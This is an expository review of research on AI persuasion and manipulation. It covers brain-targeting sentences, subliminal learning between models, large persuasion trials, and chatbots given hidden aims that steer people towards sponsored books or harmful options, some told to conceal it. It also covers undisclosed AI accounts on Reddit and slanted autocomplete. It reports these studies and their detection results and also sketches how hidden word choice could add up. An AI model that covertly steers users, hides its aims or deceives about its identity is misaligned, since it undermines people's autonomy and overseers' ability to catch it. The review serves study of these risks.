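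*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to reading. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers then fitted a formula that used the numbers GPT2-XL, an early language model, computes internally for each sentence to predict how strongly the readers' language areas would respond. They applied the formula to about 1.8 million other sentences, selected the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to new readers.

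In three new readers, the first group of sentences produced a response 85.7% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the second group produced a response 97.5% weaker. Another four readers saw the sentences grouped into blocks by kind, and the differences were smaller (12.9% stronger and 56.6% weaker). Seven people is a small sample, but the predictions held for people and sentences that were not used to fit the formula.

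This is real control over a reader's brain through text alone, but it is control over something like how hard the language areas are working. Surprising and slightly ungrammatical sentences tended to produce the strongest responses. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among the sentences that raised activity, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among those that lowered it. Tuckute and colleagues did not test whether the sentences changed what readers believed or did afterwards, and readers would almost certainly notice if an answer about bridges were written in the style of the Turin sentence.

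### Adding up two hundred small choices

An adversarial image fools a network because a vast number of trivial changes all push in the same direction. Something similar might be possible with words. Suppose an answer about a proposed bridge has 200 places where either of two synonyms would fit. In each place, suppose one synonym makes a reader 0.05 percentage points more likely to favour building the bridge than the other does, or one extra reader in 2,000. The answer then has 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, all giving the same facts.

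If the effects add, a version with the more persuasive word in all 200 places beats one with the less persuasive word in each by 200 × 0.05 = 10 points. A version with randomly chosen words has the more persuasive word in about half the places, so it falls about 5 points short of the best.

No system could always pick the more persuasive word. If it does so with probability *p*, its expected advantage over a random version is 10 × (*p* − 0.5) points, so a system that is right 60% of the time gains 1 point. If a million readers each faced a similar decision, about 10,000 of them would decide differently.

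It is hard to find out which word in a pair is more persuasive. Suppose a test shows one version to *n* readers and the other to another *n*, and about half of all readers favour a new bridge. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically throws off the result, is √(0.5/*n*). Shrinking it to the size of the effect itself, 0.0005, takes 2 million readers per version. Even then, the wrong word would come out ahead about 16% of the time.

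Two hundred experiments of that size would be hopeless, but an experimenter would not need to run them separately. Each reader could receive an answer with all 200 words chosen at random, and would then contribute to the test of every pair at once. Nor does the experimenter need much certainty about any one pair to come out ahead overall. If the effects add, the figures are roughly these:

| Readers in total | Words chosen correctly | Gain over a random version |
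|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 60% | 1.0 point |
| 4 million | 84% | 3.4 points |
| 16 million | 98% | 4.8 points |

A company with a billion users could find that many readers. But they would all have to read versions of the same answer and face the same decision, and the company would have to learn what each of them decided. Hardly any question about a particular bridge meets these conditions. What the company learned from one answer would help with another only if the wording had the same effect in both.

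Real readers may well not respond as simply as the calculation assumes. It already allows for differences in mood, knowledge and attention, which are why it requires millions of readers. Interactions between words are a more serious problem, because the calculation leaves them out. "Investment" might reassure a reader in a calm paragraph but irritate her in one that has already called the old bridge "ageing" and the repairs "costly". With 200 places where the wording can vary, there are 19,900 pairs that could interact in this way, besides larger combinations. The experiment could also miss a word that affects readers in opposite ways. If "modern" attracts half of them and puts off the other half equally, its average effect is zero and the experiment would detect nothing, although a system that knew the individual reader could still exploit the word.

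The 0.05 points are an assumption, and many pairs of synonyms may have no effect. The pairs that do are likely to differ in tone or meaning, such as "cost" and "investment". An alert reader can notice these differences, and any competent copywriter already knows which word to use, so the method depends less on anything hidden as the effect of each word grows.

A good reply to the point about measurement is that a system with an accurate model of readers would not need to test each word. Tuckute and colleagues scanned people reading 1,000 sentences and could then rank 1.8 million untested sentences. Veerabadran and colleagues designed their images without testing them on people first. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including advertisements, speeches and readers' reactions to them. It might be able to predict a great deal about the effects of words before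 anyone runs an experiment, and being right 60% of the time does not seem especially hard.

However, both of those successes had weaknesses that matter here. Among ordinary sentences, Tuckute and colleagues' predicted and observed responses had a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. That was enough to find extreme cases among 1.8 million sentences, but the extremes were conspicuously odd. Telling two ordinary versions of one sentence apart requires much finer predictions. The images each had nearly 200,000 adjustable values, a thousand times as many as the answer has pairs of synonyms, yet the smallest changes shifted people's responses by only 2 points, on a question about which people had no opinion. Adding up small changes evidently works much better on neural networks than on people.

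A system that models readers well could therefore conceivably gain around a point from neutral synonyms, but nobody has demonstrated this, and larger gains look implausible. Changing which facts it emphasises or what arguments it makes would be a better way to move readers further, and readers can at least see the emphasis and the arguments.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Text that looks meaningless to people can have a strong effect on a language model. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how it works. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining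 lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, although it never saw the instruction and its training lists never mentioned an animal.

Reading those lists of numbers would not make a person fonder of cats. The lists affect the student only through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the student's weights until it produces numbers like the teacher's, and some of those adjustments also happen to make it favour cats. Reading does nothing comparable to a human brain, so subliminal learning, despite its name, gives no reason to think that an AI could influence people in the same way by hiding a message in prose.

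Even between models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when this set was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. The student's instructions identified it as ChatGPT, as they had during training. When they correctly identified it as Qwen, the figure fell to 0.9%.

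Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover every case, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a training service whose details OpenAI does not publish.

Subliminal learning could still affect readers indirectly. A model might pick up a preference for new bridges from another model's numbers, and that preference might later bias its advice to a council. Nobody inspecting the numbers would have found anything wrong. But the preference could reach the councillors only through the words and arguments of the advice, which they can read.

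## How far AI-written text changes minds

Choosing between synonyms might move readers by about a point at most on a 100-point scale. Arguments and facts can move them much further, and researchers have measured how far in experiments with tens of thousands of people. In most of these experiments, volunteers rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group skips the conversation or chats about something neutral. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in points. A 10-point effect could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved.

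### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model combining everything that worked would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

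An oracle's answer is more like a single message than a conversation, because the reader cannot question it. This makes one of the study's side comparisons especially relevant. Some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which shifted their views by about 7 points. A conversation with the same model shifted people's views by about 10 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

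Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average. They could evidently persuade people without knowing much about them, though many people fear that an AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

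The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Of eight strategies, telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their own experiences and listen sympathetically, also did worse. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

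The researchers also built a search similar to the one assumed in the worry about oracles. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the listener saw the one with the highest prediction. This increased the opinion shift by 2.3 points for openly available models. It raised the shift for one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the search added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the replies they wrote at each turn were too similar. Where the search worked, it tended to pick replies with more factual claims. Because it chose between different arguments, the result isn't evidence that a system could gain as much by rewording a single argument.

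Relevant facts and evidence also seem to be effective at persuading voters. That is how Akbulut and colleagues summarise the finding of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 paper in *Nature* for which Lin and colleagues ran experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland.

### What happens to accuracy

Many of the factual claims that models used to persuade people were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and it rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

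Conversations with the most persuasive combinations contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than 6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced slightly more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model that has to keep supplying evidence runs out of good evidence. If so, requiring an oracle to answer accurately would remove the falsehoods but leave most of the persuasive effect. For example, a council could still receive twenty true claims that all favour a new bridge.

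### Machines against human persuaders

Early comparisons found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Of the twelve comparisons in these studies, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, both long obsolete, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

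One of the seven found an advantage for AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz and paid other people to steer them, about half the time towards the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer they were steered towards 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was widest when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). Accuracy was 70.2% among people who took the quiz alone, but only 55.1% when Claude was misleading quiz takers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did significantly better than the human persuaders only at misleading people.

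Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for people who could persuade better than AI. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said in their place.

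| Persuader | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

No individual did better than the AI. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters had. Without those limits it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

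Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add some weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener. People may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. If so, even true facts would persuade partly by bypassing people's reasoning.

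The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising donations. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

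### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose definitions of propensity and efficacy appeared earlier, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

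Some participants then turned over six cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. One version of its instructions prohibited deception, while the other called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table gives the percentage of people who switched to the side the cards or the model favoured, among those who started on the opposite side. The percentages follow from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

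| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were one-sided too, so these figures measure the effect of a conversation relative to biased text rather than to no information at all. This matters most for health, where the cards were written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. Only the version instructed to manipulate did better than the cards on health topics.

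Actions changed less than opinions. After reading the cards, 34% of participants agreed to sign a petition on the policy, compared with about 40% after talking to either version of Gemini. The difference in donations to a campaign group was small enough to be due to chance. In finance, the share of people who risked a real bonus on their chosen investment rose from 52% to 60% or slightly more. In health, Gemini had no detectable effect on what people did.

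Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Results in India differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their existing opinions less often than British and American participants did, but they more often committed to an action or gave up money.

In the policy conversations, the researchers also found manipulative tactics in 8.8% of Gemini's replies when it had only a hidden goal and in 30.3% when it had instructions to manipulate. Yet the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt produced fewer changes of opinion, but the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. How often a model uses manipulative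 tactics is therefore a poor measure of how much it changes people's minds, and training a model to stop using them might not make it much less persuasive.

Google DeepMind uses these experiments to test its models before release. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The level concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King writes that the company tested Gemini 3 Pro for this but does not say whether the model reached the level. Akbulut and colleagues report that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish about their models.

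Any such threshold is hard to apply because researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm to test whether a model is capable of it. They can observe whether a model persuades people to switch between made-up funds, but they must guess how much it could harm someone's real savings.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,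 but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of people to the side it argued for. The covert campaign would have moved about 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

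The covert version of the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who saw the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

Timing explains part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many participants had heard the covert arguments weeks before their views were measured. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument within the last day, the estimated effect on people who received it was 0.14. The researchers warn against reading this figure as causal, since these people may differ from the rest.

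The experiment shows that an AI has difficulty steering people on a subject they have not raised. The worry about oracles mainly concerns subjects people do raise, as when councillors ask about their bridge. A smaller test comes closer to that. During the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to half of them and to give the others both sides. Opinions in the two groups differed by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later. The initial difference is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

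A biased system's opportunity to persuade would depend on what people ask it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. On the researchers' own platform, everyday questions about money and work were much more common, at 4.5%.

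### The case for a ceiling

People who accept these measurements can still disagree about what a more capable system could do. Some think persuasion has a ceiling and that current models may already be near it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought, because they judge how competent and well-meaning a source is before they believe it.

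The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues supports him. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its success fell by about a point with each further question. Almost all of this decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers saw through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

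If AI-written text persuades mainly through facts, the supply of good evidence may limit how far it can change minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment with people who believed in conspiracy theories. Forbidding the AI to use facts clearly weakened its effect on their beliefs, but roughly halving the length of its replies did not. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) mentions two further reasons why persuasive AI might change little. Advertisers and political campaigns have been refining persuasion for a long time, so AI may not improve much on the best human messages, and AI-written messages on opposite sides of an issue may cancel out.

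The effects also fade, which suggests another limit on persuasion, but repeated conversations could weaken that limit. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next month. If the effects simply add up, the change levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. So a single conversation whose effect fades almost completely is weak evidence about an adviser whom people consult every week. Velez and colleagues saw no build-up over eight weeks, but most of their participants heard the argument only a few times or not at all.

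The evidence that people detect falsehoods is also mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. Warnings have had inconsistent results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short general warning beforehand gave people some protection. In the conspiracy experiment, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. These results may be compatible, since the AI in the conspiracy experiment was arguing against false beliefs, and people who know that someone wants to persuade them can still recognise good evidence.

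### The argument from earned trust

The opposing view is that these experiments study people with no history of relying on the AI. Participants spend ten minutes with an unfamiliar program, often after learning that it may be wrong. Someone who has relied on an AI for years and found it nearly always right has good reason to believe it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, illustrates this argument by imagining a busy politician whose AI tells her that a trusted adviser is secretly working against her. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Her staff use the same AI, so their reports agree with it. When she asks for evidence that the adviser is loyal, the AI gives her the weakest available.

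She has been careful. Suppose that before the AI accused the adviser, she put the chance of disloyalty at 10%, and that the AI has been right about 98% of the questions she could check. If it is equally likely to be wrong on any question, she should multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 0.98/0.02, or 49. That gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, an 84% chance that the accusation is true. But an AI that lied only on the one question that mattered could have the same record. Her calculation assumes that the questions she could check are a fair sample of all of them, and she cannot confirm that from the record.

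The essay also claims that distrust is a disadvantage, because people who check everything will fall behind those who don't. It concludes that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal adviser, and that this would be enough. It does not claim that an AI could convince any person of any claim.

The oldest evidence on this side is an anecdote. In role-playing games, Yudkowsky talked some of his gatekeepers into letting him out of an imaginary box. He did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can examine which arguments worked. The games also did not include a long period in which he first gave the gatekeepers good advice.

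Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested how a short record of right or wrong answers affects an AI assistant's persuasiveness. In their first experiment, 123 students answered tricky questions about science and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the model always disagreed with them. It persuaded them 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations. If it had been wrong in all four, it persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer, 23 of 24 students accepted it.

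The researchers chose that last question because the students had very little confidence in their original answers to it. The figures therefore show how much a trusted assistant can sway people who are unsure, which is when people tend to ask for advice. When participants were already very confident, false answers persuaded them less than true ones.

People adjust their trust, as Mercier would expect, but only when somebody tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues found that without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Few users get quick, clear feedback outside an experiment. For example, a council that replaces its bridge will never find out how long the old one would have lasted.

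### Results that would favour each view

According to the argument from earned trust, the same slanted answer should move a long-standing user further than a new one. An experimenter could test this by giving people an accurate assistant for six months, then having it answer a question they had asked, with a slanted answer for half of them and a balanced one for the rest. Other participants would get the same answers from an unfamiliar program. If the slant moved the long-standing users no further than the new ones, trust would matter much less than the essay suggests. The evidence so far is only suggestive. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

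Mercier's view would face a harder test on subjects where people can never check the answer. If users grew warier of a slanted adviser even there, perhaps because it contradicted itself or other things they knew, the case for a natural defence would be much stronger. If they grew warier only on subjects where the truth soon emerges, a system could keep its reputation by being honest on those subjects alone.

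Repeating one experiment with each new generation of models would show whether there is a limit to how far a single conversation can move people. The best version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points in the 2025 experiments, and a mixture of mostly newer models moved them about 13 in the 2026 contest. The gain is small, but the two projects used different issues and instructions, so it is weak evidence that the effects are levelling off. If much more capable models still moved people by about 13 points under the same conditions, that would be good evidence for Mercier's side. Results of 25 or 30 points would refute the idea that current models are close to the limit, especially if the newer models made no more factual claims than the older ones.

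## Whether readers and checkers notice the influence

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the model argues openly for one side, so participants have little to detect. The third premise of the argument about oracles concerns influence that neither readers nor anyone checking the answers for them notices. To test this premise, researchers have to measure both whether people do what a system steers them towards and whether they realise it steered them.

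### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both in an imitation online bookshop. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone unaffected by promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

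The shop had five versions. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books first. In the other four, people talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The first chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, but none to hide the persuasion. The third had the same instructions, but the shop warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

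| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to conceal its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, and the five models did about equally well.

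After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. So most people who missed the steering never suspected any, while those who suspected it were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

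The score probably understates what people knew, since it reached only 35.1% even in the version that warned people and labelled the books in front of them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion the shop had announced didn't count as bias. But the scores also imply that about one person in ten reported bias in the two versions without persuasion, and the concealing chatbot raised suspicion only slightly above that level.

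Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and by a negligible 1.2 with the search engine. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, which may be too strong. The sponsored books were as good as any others, so people had little reason to regret their choice, and most participants had already preferred a dollar to the book. A fall of 5 points also means that about one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds.

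### What concealment costs

When the chatbots concealed their persuasion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by about a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. But a fifth of people would have chosen one anyway, so the chatbots' effect fell by about half, from about 41 percentage points to 21. The detection score also fell by about half.

The models apparently concealed their persuasion by doing less of it. Without the instruction to conceal, they connected sponsored books to the customer's own tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. They gave the other books caveats 55 points more often and flat descriptions 42 points more often. With the instruction, these gaps shrank to 33, 38 and 8 points. Differences in tactics and style accounted statistically for over 90% of the gap in success between the two versions. The tactics most closely associated with success were the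 caveats and flat descriptions, which made the alternatives look worse. A customer would have trouble noticing these, because a dull description of one book doesn't draw attention to the chatbot's enthusiasm for another.

A seller who only wanted sales would do better without concealment. If noticing the bias made no difference to what people chose, the unconcealed chatbot would win about 32 extra choices per 100 customers from people who noticed nothing, and the concealing one only about 18. Concealment makes sense when being caught would have severe consequences, for instance if one complaint would lead the owners to shut the system down. An oracle with a wary keeper would be in that position. These figures come from one low-stakes purchase and a few models, though, and a more capable system might conceal its influence while losing less of its persuasive effect.

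### Advisers with a hidden aim

A smaller trial found a similar pattern with harmful advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker whose subscription fees would eventually break the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. GPT-4o had neutral instructions in one group and a hidden aim in the other two, which was to steer people towards a particular harmful option. In one of those two groups, it also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

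On financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when GPT-4o had a hidden aim, 59.6% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% when it was neutral. On emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial problems, with 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral version.

Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some said so in their comments. On financial problems, 13.2% voiced suspicion of the model with a hidden aim and 28.9% of the model that also had a list of tactics, while nobody suspected the neutral one. Adding the tactics therefore seems to have raised more suspicion without making the model more successful. But each group had roughly 40 people, so the difference is between about five people and eleven. On emotional problems,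 fewer than one in ten voiced suspicion in any group. Others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

### Undisclosed accounts on a debating forum

People have also encountered covert AI persuasion outside the laboratory. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model ranked them, and an account posted the top-ranked one without saying that an AI had written it. The researchers tailored some replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which other models had inferred from earlier posts.

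The objections came only after the study had ended and the researchers had written to the moderators. That suggests the accounts passed as human for four months among people who enjoy scrutinising arguments, although nobody measured how many users had private doubts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. In 64.7%, the account appealed to personal experience, which no language model has. In 42.9%, it claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma.

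These comments deceived people about who was writing, which a system known to be an AI could not do in the same way, so the analysis is more useful for what it shows about detection. Of the comments, 93.3% contained disagreement or correction and 74.8% cited outside sources, whereas earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments claim no authority of any kind. No one could have noticed this pattern from a single comment, since plenty of people disagree and cite sources, but someone who had all the comments from these accounts could have. However, Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same discussions, so differences in subject may explain part of the contrast.

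### Suggestions that finish a writer's sentence

An AI can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

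Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two newer experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, in which over 2,500 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When one participant typed "In my view," the assistant completed the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the American constitution. People who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. This is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about the same shift as in the open conversations described earlier. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

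In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while showing them a replay of their own writing session, to find out why writers miss the influence. Suggestions usually appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. The writers then judged and developed the suggested idea instead of looking for one of their own. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Records of 1,291 sessions support this account: subjects in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly.

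This helps explain how a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. A council clerk drafting a briefing might delete a suggested sentence about the danger of old bridges and then write her own paragraph about danger. Because she wrote every word herself, she would have little reason to ask where the subject came from.

### Why some warnings work

Naaman's team also tried warning people about the slanted suggestions, both before and after the task, but he says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The warning and labels in the bookshop reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the reduction would be less than a third of the chatbot's effect.

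Results were better in the two experiments on political conversations, with 3,208 people in all, described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. A short warning that an AI can have instructions to persuade cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them distrust everything.

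One possible explanation is that a warning helps people who have counterarguments. Someone warned that an AI will argue about housing policy can recall objections she already knows. She has none for a novel she has never heard of, and while writing she is thinking about her own next sentence. Nobody has tested this by using the same warning in all three settings.

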